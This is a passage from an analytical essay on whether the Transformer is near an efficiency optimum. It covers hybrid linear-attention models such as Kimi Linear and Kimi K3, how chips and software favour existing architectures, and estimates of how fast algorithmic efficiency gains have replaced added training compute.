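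Two designs can look equally efficient on a scaling curve, which tracks loss, and still differ in what they can do. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models with six kinds of linear attention, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion. The models mixed linear and full attention layers in different proportions. The proportion hardly affected how well they predicted text, but models with more full attention were clearly better at recalling specific facts from the text, especially when there were fewer than three linear layers for each full one. The paper recommends three to six linear layers for each full one.

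### The best test of a hybrid

A hybrid uses linear attention in most layers and full attention in a few, so that it can still look up any earlier token exactly. Kimi Linear is the most careful large comparison of a hybrid with a Transformer. Moonshot trained three mixture-of-experts models, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The first used MLA in every layer. The other two had three linear-attention layers for each MLA layer, with one using Gated DeltaNet and the other Kimi Delta Attention.

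| Test | MLA only | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (mostly knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| Average of long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear did at least as well as full attention on all of these, and its largest advantage was in knowledge. Its cache was up to 75% smaller, because only a quarter of the layers need one. At 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, Kimi Linear processed prompts no faster than the full-attention model, but at a million tokens it was 2.9 times as fast and could generate up to six times as many tokens per second.

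The Gated DeltaNet hybrid differs from Kimi Linear only in how the state fades, yet it did worse than full attention on long texts, so whether a hybrid beats full attention depends heavily on details. Kimi Linear also lost some of its lead after fine-tuning, when the full-attention model did slightly better on EvalPlus and on one general test.

In a smaller experiment with equal compute, Moonshot varied the proportion of layers. The last column converts its results into nats.

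| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity on new text | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 | 1.753 |
| 1 | 5.66 | 1.733 |
| 3 | 5.65 | 1.732 |
| 7 | 5.70 | 1.740 |
| 15 | 5.82 | 1.761 |

In the first row, replacing three quarters of the full attention with linear attention lowered the loss by 0.021 nats. This is surprising because full attention takes more computation, and one might expect it to give better predictions. Part of the improvement may come from the linear layers' short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. Removing the convolution raised the loss by 0.009 nats. A Transformer can have convolutions too, so the gap might be somewhat smaller with a fairer baseline.

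Moonshot also fitted scaling laws to five sizes of each design and found that full attention needed about 1.16 times as much compute as Kimi Linear to reach the same loss. It had tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for Kimi Linear, so the comparison is probably not biased in Kimi Linear's favor. At the present growth rate, frontier training compute increases by a factor of 1.16 in about one month.

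### Other recent designs

Moonshot then used the hybrid in a far larger model, *Kimi K3* (2026), which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, 24 of its 93 layers have full attention: every fourth layer and the last one. CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 came fourth among 580 models on an independent index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A model can therefore get close to the frontier with linear attention in three quarters of its layers.

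It is harder to tell from K3 how much the hybrid contributed. The announcement, Kimi (2026), puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, but credits several changes, including a larger and sparser set of experts and better data. Another change is attention residuals, which let each layer weight the outputs of earlier layers instead of just adding them up. Chen and colleagues put the gain from attention residuals at 1.25 times. If the gains multiply, attention residuals and the hybrid together account for a factor of about 1.45, and everything else for about 1.7.

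Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, has a similar design, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer. It has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and did better than the company's Qwen3-32B for less than a tenth of the training cost. But Qwen3-32B is dense and uses more than ten times as many parameters for each token, so most of the saving must come from Qwen3-Next's mixture of experts.

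Mamba-3 is the strongest recent result for a model without full attention. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) trained versions with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The best version scored about two points higher than a Transformer of the same size, averaged across standard tests. However, it was worse at retrieving information from the text, and the researchers expect such layers to be used mostly in hybrids that also include attention. These models are too small to establish how the design would perform at frontier scale.

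Small tests can miss weaknesses that appear in larger models, as the Chinese company MiniMax reported. Its MiniMax-01 model of January 2025 had 456 billion parameters and seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. In October 2025 the company went back to full attention in every layer for its M2 model. It said such hybrids had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks but were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning once the models were larger. It also found the software for linear attention immature, particularly for reusing saved prompts.

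MiniMax and Moonshot may both be right. MiniMax used a simpler update in its linear layers, without the delta rule, and had fewer full-attention layers to make up for the linear layers' weaknesses. Moonshot hasn't abandoned full attention either. Chen and colleagues report that one of Moonshot's leading researchers said the company kept it in K3 because it hadn't found anything better and didn't want to change too much at once.

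Some designs don't change attention. DeepSeek's Engram module uses the last two to four tokens to look up a list of numbers in a huge table, so the model doesn't have to recompute common phrases and facts. In a controlled comparison from January 2026, DeepSeek replaced some of the experts in a 27-billion-parameter model with such tables, keeping the number of parameters and operations the same. Scores rose by about three points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and by five on BBH, a test of reasoning. V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in these tables. The text alone determines which entries the model needs, so the program can fetch them early from cheap memory outside the chip. The tables are relevant to Dettmers's argument because they add parameters without adding much traffic to the memory that limits a GPU.

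### The evidence that attention is hard to beat

Many earlier proposals failed to displace the Transformer. At Google, Narang, Chung and colleagues tested dozens of published improvements under equal conditions for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small changes, used more parameters or computation, or had been developed in the software used for the tests. Moonshot and DeepSeek also got their results in their own software, so other laboratories may not get the same gains.

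*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The ordinary Transformer improved most reliably as it grew, though other designs beat it at particular sizes. The best design changed with size, which is a good reason to distrust any result from a single size. The study tested an early kind of linear attention, without the delta rule or learned fading, so its failure is weak evidence about Kimi Linear.

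Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that computing attention takes time proportional to the square of the text's length, and that no algorithm can do substantially better. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles can't be solved much faster than by trying every combination. Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, showed that the difficulty depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. If they are small enough, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in almost linear time. Above a certain size, no algorithm can do this if the same conjecture is true.

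The size of the attention scores matters because attention weights each token by the exponential of its score. If the scores are small, all tokens get similar weights and a summary of the text is nearly as good as the text itself, but with large scores one token can dominate, and the algorithm has to find it.

These proofs cover only exact attention and close approximations to it, in the worst case, so they don't show that the Transformer can't be beaten, as is sometimes claimed. A model that skips most tokens, as DeepSeek's do, may approximate attention poorly on some artificial input and still predict real text just as well. The proofs don't apply to linear attention at all, because it computes a different function. A language model has to predict the next token correctly, and no one has proved that this requires the weights in the formula above.

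The proofs don't cover the feed-forward blocks, which do most of the arithmetic in short texts. They also don't rule out savings by a constant factor. V4's indexer still compares each token with a merged form of the whole text, yet the model needs only a fraction of V3.2's operations. The copying result is the more serious obstacle because users want models to copy text, but it rules out only models whose entire record has a fixed size, and a single layer of full attention is enough to avoid that limit.

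### How near the optimum

On the chips developers can buy today, the Transformer is not quite the most efficient design for training. Kimi Linear reached the same loss with less compute, but the advantage was small and the result comes from one company. Dettmers's claim is therefore nearly right for training on short texts, but it is wrong for serving users with long texts, at least about the Transformer as it was in 2024. A model with Llama's shape caches 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, while V4.1-Flash averages 22 bytes. Most of that improvement came after his essay or in the months just before it.

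The same numbers are evidence against the stronger claim that physics leaves no room for a better design. That claim treated data movement as the limit, and developers have since cut the data that attention moves more than a hundredfold on existing chips. With short texts, though, most of the data moved is model parameters, and better attention doesn't reduce that. Today's compressed models may still be close to a physical limit, but nobody has calculated what it is.

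Dettmers's position is strongest on how quickly loss falls with compute, because none of these comparisons shows that a new architecture makes the curve steeper. Moonshot's scaling experiment couldn't have shown this reliably, since its largest model used less than nine times the compute of its smallest. As far as anyone can tell, a hybrid provides a one-time 1.16-fold gain in compute efficiency, after which returns diminish as they do for a Transformer.

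Whether another architecture can beat the Transformer depends partly on whether a hybrid still counts as one. DeepSeek-V4's report says that the model retains the Transformer architecture, which is reasonable, since every layer still scores earlier text and takes a weighted sum. Kimi K3 is harder to classify because 69 of its 93 layers can't access individual earlier tokens and have more in common with the recurrent networks of the 1990s than with standard attention. But it keeps the Transformer's feed-forward blocks and stack of layers, and it relies on full attention for exact recall.

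Dettmers describes the Transformer broadly, as a model that combines local computation with a way to pool distant information. K3 and Mamba both fit this description, as would almost any successor, so his claim is hard to disprove but nearly empty. His prediction that changes in the pooling will bring very little is more useful. So far it has been right about the loss but wrong about the computing resources needed for long texts. A clearer break from the Transformer would be a frontier model that could copy and retrieve as well as a Transformer without any layer that can look up earlier tokens individually. Neither Moonshot nor Alibaba has tried to do without such layers in its large models.

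## How chips and software favour the architecture they were built for

Today's chips and software suit the Transformer so well that a model without attention layers might never get a fair test. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) named this problem. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. If the Transformer won this way, its long dominance is only weak evidence that it is close to optimal.

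### Ideas that came before their machines

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the methods they needed by 1989, including a way to calculate how each parameter affects the error, but few others took deep networks seriously until about 2012. Ordinary processors (CPUs) worked through instructions largely in sequence and fetched data through one narrow channel, so they were very slow at large matrix multiplications. Then researchers began to use GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

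Software delayed neural networks too. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which were good for writing logical rules but cumbersome for neural networks. Several parallel computers of that period also favored logic programs. Hooker's oldest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a general-purpose computer that he never built, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Others rediscovered its principles a century later.

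These cases show that unsuitable machines can delay a good idea for decades. But all of these ideas eventually succeeded, and those that would have failed on any machine are mostly forgotten. Hooker's more recent example is capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognizing images that ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. They never caught on, and it's unclear whether they deserved to. Hooker acknowledges that it's hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

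### Fast and slow arithmetic on the same chip

Most of an AI chip's arithmetic capacity is in its matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III* gives an H100's speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the matrix units and 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second outside them. A design that can't express its work as matrix multiplication therefore runs at a fifteenth of the speed or less.

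Even attention fits the hardware imperfectly, because it has to exponentiate every score, and an H100 can do about 500 8-bit matrix operations in the time it takes to do one exponential. Programmers have spent years arranging attention kernels so that the exponentials overlap with multiplications, and few rival designs have had as much work from specialists.

Chip makers have good reasons to keep favoring matrix multiplication. They have to design chips two to three years ahead, and according to Hooker, a chip pays off only if its main use lasts for more than three years. A manufacturer that starts now has to guess what people will run from about 2029 into the 2030s. In November 2026, AMD completed its purchase of World Labs, which develops models of three-dimensional scenes, for about $8 billion. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports that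 AMD expects the purchase to help it plan its products by giving it a better understanding of how the most advanced models are changing.

Hooker expected chips to support some neglected ideas within a few generations. One was unstructured sparsity, in which a developer sets the least important weights to zero, wherever they are in the model. The H100, released two years later, could still skip zeros only if they followed a fixed pattern.

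### The break-even rule

Researchers often advertise a new architecture by the number of operations it saves. To find out how much time it saves, one also has to know how fast the chip performs the operations that remain:

real speedup = (old operations ÷ new operations) × (new utilization ÷ old utilization)

Suppose a new design reaches the same loss as the Transformer with a third of the operations, but runs at 15% utilization while the Transformer runs at 45%. The speedup is 3 × 15/45 = 1, so training takes just as long.

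A design that does all its arithmetic outside the matrix units of an H100 can reach at most 67 teraflops, or 6.8% of the chip's 16-bit rating of 989. Meta trained Llama 3 405B at 41% of that rating. To train as fast, the new design would need at most a sixth as many operations, even if its software were perfect.

Lower hardware utilization can cancel a small gain in compute efficiency. If the Transformer runs at 45% utilization, Kimi Linear's 1.16-fold compute advantage disappears once the hybrid's utilization drops to 39%. A team with slightly worse kernels could test the same design and conclude that it offers no benefit.

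Replacing only a small part of the model doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose attention takes 10% of training time, and a substitute needs a third as many operations but each takes 15 times as long. The substitute then takes 10% × 15/3 = 50% of the original training time, so the whole run takes 40% longer.

For text generation, the rule should instead compare bytes moved and memory bandwidth achieved. Linear attention can be worthwhile for this task even though it leaves nearly all of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

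The rule also leaves out the work and expense of switching. A developer has to find new training settings, pay for a new training run, and adapt the programs that serve users. The last step can take a lot of work. DeepSeek-V4's compressed cache, for example, holds several kinds of records of different sizes. Shan and colleagues describe how the developers of the serving program vLLM had to devise memory blocks that fit both of the model's compression rates and group the records by size to avoid wasting space.

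Switching costs matter less to a developer whose compute spending is growing quickly. Suppose switching costs 30% of one year's compute bill and then saves 14% a year, as a 1.16-fold efficiency gain would. If the bill stays constant, the developer needs over two years to recover the cost, and someone may have found a better design by then. If the bill grows 3.5-fold a year, as frontier training costs have, the first year's savings more than cover the cost. Leading companies can therefore justify switching for gains that would be too small for a university laboratory.

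### How Mamba changed to fit the chip

The state-space model Mamba is the clearest case of researchers changing an architecture to suit a chip. The first version, from 2023, updated its state one token at a time and made no use of matrix units for this. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified the update so that the whole state table of a head fades at a single rate, instead of having separate rates for its entries. With the resulting design, Mamba-2, a program can process a text in chunks during training:

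1. Within each chunk, compute the output as if no text had come before it. This uses a table of scores between tokens, much like attention.
2. Compute the state that each chunk would leave behind if it stood alone.
3. Pass the states along from chunk to chunk, fading the older ones.
4. Correct each chunk's output for the state it received.

Every step except the third consists of matrix multiplications, which the chip can do for all chunks at once. With chunks of 256 tokens, a text of 16,384 tokens needs 64 sequential updates instead of 16,384.

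For a head with lists of 128 numbers, the old token-by-token update takes about 82,000 operations per token. The new chunked method takes up to 197,000, or 2.4 times as many, but does nearly all of them on units that are 15 times as fast. By the break-even rule, it could be about six times as fast overall. Dao and Gu measured a speedup of 2 to 8 times over Mamba's already optimized program.

"Transformers are SSMs", the paper that introduced Mamba-2, describes its simplification of Mamba as a slight loss of expressive power in return for much faster training. The faster method made it practical to use a state eight times as large, which probably more than made up for the loss. A Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters did better than a Mamba model of about the same size trained on the same text. So fitting the design to the chip doesn't seem to have harmed the model here, though nobody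 can train the unrestricted design with such a large state efficiently enough to be sure.

Mamba-2 still left the matrix units idle when it generated text. *ReplaySSM* (2026) counts only 0.63 operations per byte moved, and serving more users at once doesn't raise that ratio because each user has a separate state. In *Mamba-3* (2026), Lahoti and colleagues allow each update to add several key-value products to the state instead of one. The state stays the same size, so the chip moves hardly any more data, and the update becomes a small matrix multiplication. Four products per update would give roughly four times as many operations per byte, for very little extra time. But *Mamba-3* puts the ratio with one product at only about 2.5 by its own method of counting, so even the new version does far too little arithmetic to keep an H100's matrix units busy.

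Software also favoured the Transformer. Dao and Gu call the tools built around it a major obstacle to new architectures, and Goomba Lab's *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part IV* notes that Transformers had benefited from seven years of work on such tools. For example, when developers split a layer of the original Mamba across several chips, the chips had to exchange and combine their partial results twice, compared with once for a comparable Transformer layer. Mamba-2 removed the extra exchange.

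The first kernels for Mamba-2 were also slower than they needed to be. Engineers writing for PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI, later merged the five kernels into one that ran 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast on A100s and H100s. In *mamba 2 triton*, a programmer reports running 1.56 times as fast as the standard kernels on an H200. These gains apply only to the state-space part of the model, but comparisons that used the earlier kernels understated how fast Mamba-2 could run.

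### Models shaped for particular chips

Developers also adjust Transformers to the chips they own. A matrix unit handles tables of a fixed width. If that width is 256 and a layer is 384 numbers wide, the unit needs two passes. The second pass is half empty, so the unit wastes a quarter of its capacity across the two. On a chip with units 128 wide, the same layer fills exactly three passes.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the research firm, says DeepSeek sized V3's experts for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, and V4's for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's chips. He thinks highly of Google's TPUs but says they run DeepSeek's models badly. TPUs differ from Nvidia's GPUs in the width of their matrix units and in how they are networked. Nvidia connects up to 72 GPUs through switches, while Google connects about 8,000 TPUs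 without switches, so data may have to pass through other chips on the way. Google's network is therefore probably less suited to a model with many scattered experts.

Most of the best open models come from Chinese companies that design them for GPUs, so people who want to run them have a reason to buy GPUs, even if they never design a model themselves. Patel thinks this now protects Nvidia more than CUDA does. CUDA is Nvidia's programming system, which people usually credit with keeping its customers loyal.

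He also claims that if a company designs the model, the software and the chip together, a twofold gain in each can multiply to a hundredfold gain instead of an eightfold one. He offers no measurement of this and admits that the separate contributions are hard to disentangle. His examples suggest that the fit between model and chip is temporary. He says Google designed Gemini 3 around one generation of TPU and the next Gemini model around the next generation, and that models designed this way run poorly on older chips. If so, companies already redo much of this work for every generation of chip, and could fit a different architecture to the next one instead.

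### Chips that run only one kind of model

Some companies have tried to gain speed by giving up flexibility. In 2024 the startup Etched announced Sohu, a chip with the Transformer built into its circuits. Etched said the chip was an order of magnitude faster than Nvidia's B200 but couldn't run convolutional or recurrent networks. If such chips had replaced more flexible ones, a new architecture would have had no hardware to run on.

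Etched has since changed course. In June it announced that it had a working chip, which ran DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama as well as Mamba, a kind of recurrent network (Etched, 2026). In July it described its hardware as "architecture-agnostic" and told customers that they need not bet on a single model design. It shipped its first rack that month, to the trading firm Jane Street, and by August it had a valuation of $21 billion and more than $1 billion in contracts. But it had released no benchmark results from outside testers by the start of July, according to eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026), so it is hard to say how well its hardware runs Mamba or any other model.

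Etched hasn't explained the change, but a chip limited to the standard Transformer of 2024 couldn't run a hybrid such as Kimi K3. The company presumably found that customers preferred a somewhat slower chip to one that might soon be useless.

Taalas, a Canadian startup, went further by building a particular model's parameters into the chip. Its first product, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports the company's figure of 17,000 tokens a second for each user. If an H100 has to fetch 8 billion 8-bit parameters for every token, its memory limits a single user to about 420 tokens a second. The HC1 is about 40 times as fast because its parameters stay in the circuits that use them. For the parameters at least, this avoids the data movement that Dettmers regards as the basic limit.

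The drawback is that nobody can update the model. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, says a different model requires a new chip, which takes about two months to make. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for up to $2.9 billion, nearly half of it conditional. It plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs but has not named a product or a date.

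Taalas's approach might reduce lock-in to existing architectures, even though it hard-wires each chip for a single model. Its two-month turnaround is far shorter than the two to three years that a normal chip takes. If Taalas could hard-wire a new architecture as quickly as a new version of Llama, the developer of an unusual design would no longer have to wait for the industry to support it. So far, Taalas has demonstrated its approach only on one small Transformer, and the developer would still have to train the model on ordinary chips.

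### How easily developers can switch

Hybrid models offer the best evidence that lock-in is weak. Neural networks waited decades for suitable hardware, whereas Mamba-style layers went from a research paper in 2023 to large released models within about three years. Even Nvidia used them in Nemotron 3 Super, although no company has more to gain from the current approach. However, these layers succeeded only after researchers rewrote them as matrix multiplications, so they are better evidence that a new design can fit into the existing system than that it can succeed outside it.

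Companies run similar models on very different chips. Patel says Anthropic trains mostly on TPUs and serves users mainly on Amazon's Trainium chips and on GPUs. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software could run them on the first day. With V4, Huawei's could too, and DeepSeek served some of its own customers from Huawei chips from the start. AMD's chips took weeks to become competitive. These examples show that developers can move away from Nvidia, but not that they can move away from the Transformer, because all these chips have matrix units and suit the same broad kind of model.

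Some evidence suggests that other designs can also move between chips. In *Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching for Inference* (2026), one Mamba-2 program ran unchanged on a Google TPU and an Nvidia GPU, though only with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Besides matrix units, Huawei's chips have separate cores for other arithmetic and a small general-purpose processor for irregular work. Shan and colleagues found that Huawei uses that processor to plan which parts of DeepSeek-V4's sparse attention each core should handle while the other cores run the main computation, and that the planning adds almost no time.

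AI-written kernels should make switching easier, and Patel thinks they have already weakened Nvidia's software advantage. They would help an unfamiliar architecture most, since it has no hand-written kernels. But better code can't make a chip's matrix units run an operation that isn't a matrix multiplication.

Researchers can also influence what manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers should develop methods for expected hardware before it is widely available, which would give manufacturers a market to aim for. DeepSeek similarly publishes the changes it would like to see in future chips. A small laboratory with a strange idea has much less influence, and Hooker was worried about ideas of this kind.

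*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that developers may be neglecting text diffusion for lack of suitable hardware. A diffusion model drafts a whole passage and then refines it repeatedly, instead of writing one token after another. However, many such models are themselves Transformers and do a lot of arithmetic for each parameter they fetch, which suits GPUs, so if they remain rare, hardware is probably not the main reason.

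### Lock-in or a true optimum

Both lock-in and a true optimum would keep the Transformer dominant, so its dominance isn't enough to distinguish between them. Measuring rival designs by operations as well as by time would provide more useful evidence. If rivals often reached the same loss with far fewer operations but took longer, chips and software would be holding them back. Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues at Google tested gave no better predictions for the same amount of computation. Slow hardware can't explain that result, so it is evidence against lock-in. But those ideas came from people who worked on existing chips and had probably dropped anything that ran too slowly to test.

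Another test is whether the gap between the Transformer and a rival shrinks as programmers improve the rival's software. If it does, the gap was partly an accident of history, as it was for Mamba-2. MiniMax returned to full attention partly because the software for the alternatives was immature, which programmers can fix, and partly because the alternatives were weaker at reasoning, which a faster chip wouldn't fix. A model that keeps only a fixed-size record of earlier text provably can't copy arbitrarily long texts on any hardware, so models would probably keep some way of looking up earlier tokens even if nobody had ever built a GPU.

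The most direct test would be to design two chips with the same area, power and manufacturing process, one for Transformers and one for a rival architecture, and compare the energy each uses per token at the same loss. *Mamba-Family State-Space Model Kernels on a Programmable CGLA* (2026) lists several research chips for Mamba, so building the rival's chip looks feasible. Beating an ordinary GPU wouldn't show that the rival is more efficient, because a chip specialized for any architecture usually runs it better than a general one does.

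Until someone does this, the modest gains from new architectures are evidence only about designs that work well as matrix multiplications. A much better design could exist outside that group, and Dettmers has not shown otherwise. But it would probably need a new chip, and a company that began designing one today would have it in 2028 at the earliest, after the period his forecast covers. Lock-in therefore weakens his claim that the Transformer is close to a physical optimum, but it also makes a radically different design less likely to overcome diminishing returns within that period.

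## How far efficiency gains have replaced added compute

If no radically different design arrives before 2028, developers will have to rely on smaller improvements, such as better training methods, cleaner text and adjustments to the Transformer. These have already saved a great deal of compute, but it is much less certain how fast the savings are growing and whether they would continue if compute stopped growing.

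### How to measure a saving

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function f of compute, where the new method using C/f(C) operations performs as well as the old one using C. If f is the same at every scale, one number describes the improvement. Otherwise, the gain depends on the scale at which it is measured.

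Researchers can measure how much compute an improvement replaces by ablation, which means removing the improvement from a model and finding out how much more compute the model then needs to perform as well. This shows which improvement caused the saving, but few researchers can afford to do it with large models. Researchers can also collect many published models and estimate how much of their progress remains after accounting for the compute they used. This covers large models, but compute grew as methods improved, so their effects are hard to separate.

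In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of language models that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. According to a later critique that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the correlation between compute and methods may have inflated such estimates about tenfold.

### An attempt to account for the 22,000

Gundlach's team at MIT tried to identify the individual improvements behind that number. They started with a small modern Transformer and reversed one choice at a time: the function applied in each feed-forward block, the way the model encodes word order, the rescaling of numbers between layers, the schedule for training step sizes, and the optimizer, which turns measured errors into changes to the parameters. Most of these choices improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

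The improvements also overlapped. The individual gains, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9, a third less on a logarithmic scale. This is direct evidence for Dettmers's argument that new ideas in a mature field overlap with old ones.

A gain of 7.9 is far below 22,000, so the team tested whether some improvements grow with scale. They trained LSTMs, Transformers without most of the post-2017 changes, and modern Transformers at various sizes up to 29 million parameters. The last column uses each model type's scaling exponent to calculate the compute needed to halve the reducible loss.

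| Design | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times as much |
| Transformer without the later changes | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

These multiples are far above the 49 from the corrected Chinchilla fit. Another team that used the same tokenizer found similarly low exponents, so the text and tokenizer may explain much of the difference. The comparison between designs is more informative. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats.

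Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the compute used by a notable 2023 model, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Because the gains multiply, the table gives each change's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 scale | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's advice | 352 | 72% |
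| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the total. The estimate is still 6.5 times lower than 22,000, and better data, better tokenizers or error could explain the gap.

The extrapolation is very long, because the 2023 budget is some 65,000 times the compute used to train the largest Transformer in the experiments, which was about 2 × 10^17 operations by the rule of thumb for training compute. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, the total would be 485, and if it were a quarter larger, 35,860, with the measured loss at 10^16 operations held fixed. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The factor of 3.7 is also uncertain because it relies on Hoffmann's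 original constants. With the corrected fit, the same calculation gives about 2.4.

### One steeper curve in a decade

The post-2017 changes hardly affected the exponent, so they were one-off gains of the kind Dettmers describes. But replacing the LSTM with the Transformer seems to have made the curve steeper, which weakens his argument because it contradicts the idea that the data alone sets the exponent and architecture can only shift the curve. If a successor raised the Transformer's exponent by the same proportion, halving the reducible loss would take about 16 times as much compute instead of 49. We don't know how often a new architecture makes the curve steeper, because this is only one example.

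The second change, correcting the ratio of parameters to text, was a one-off. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that developers took until 2022 to notice their mistake partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge.

A future breakthrough could be easy to miss for the same reason. A design with a better exponent may look no better than the existing design in a small test, or even worse, and a laboratory that can't run a large test would discard it. If compute stopped growing, developers would lose some of the benefit of the scale-dependent methods they already have and find it harder to discover new ones.

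Scale-dependent gains can also make progress look faster than it is. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with steadily more compute, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year without any new inventions. Its efficiency gain over a dense Transformer would stay at about a factor of two.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this has little effect on AI companies' own estimates. He guesses that they compare each new method with one from a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale, so growth in compute inflates the result only slightly. He wants the companies to publish the data that would settle this.

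The MIT experiments left out changes in the training text, which may be more important than most changes to the model. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han combined public model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer text was equivalent to 12 times as much compute, and newer recipes to 3.7 times as much. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so Patel and Han judged the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which made the results noisier.

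### Sixfold, 13-fold and 60-fold a year

More recent estimates of progress vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They did it as follows:

1. Combine the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.
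2. Find how much compute alone raises the score, using models that differ in size but share a training recipe. In three families of Meta's Llama models, tenfold compute added about 0.39 points on average.
3. Subtract the contribution of compute from the scores of the leading models. What is left rose by about 0.30 points a year.
4. Convert those 0.30 points back into compute, which gives a factor of about six.

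The leading score rose by 0.55 points a year overall, so on this estimate better methods account for slightly more than half of the progress and added compute for the rest. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, gives a higher guess of 60% to 80% for the share due to methods.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on the second step, which uses only three families of four models each. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, an assumption that the MIT experiments cast doubt on. Reasoning models also do better on the benchmarks, and they save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to about a tenfold gain in pretraining compute,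 which developers can't simply repeat.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This includes the effects of cheaper chips, better serving software, lower precision and smaller models trained on more text, so it should be higher than an estimate of training efficiency. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) cites a similar, earlier figure from the AI Index, which found that the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024, or about 17-fold a year.

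Falling prices benefit users of existing abilities, but they don't show how much it will cost a developer to create new ones. Rates of progress in catching up with an older model can be even higher, and *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives one in its title. A commenter objects that the result comes mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A later model can match an inefficient one with much less compute without improving much on the best methods available when the older model was trained.

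### Anthropic's smaller training runs

Some of the best evidence that methods can replace compute comes from Anthropic, which builds leading models. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A run of 10^26 operations is still about 15 times as large as Nvidia's run for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but it is a tenth of the 10^27 that Josh You had discussed as the next big step.

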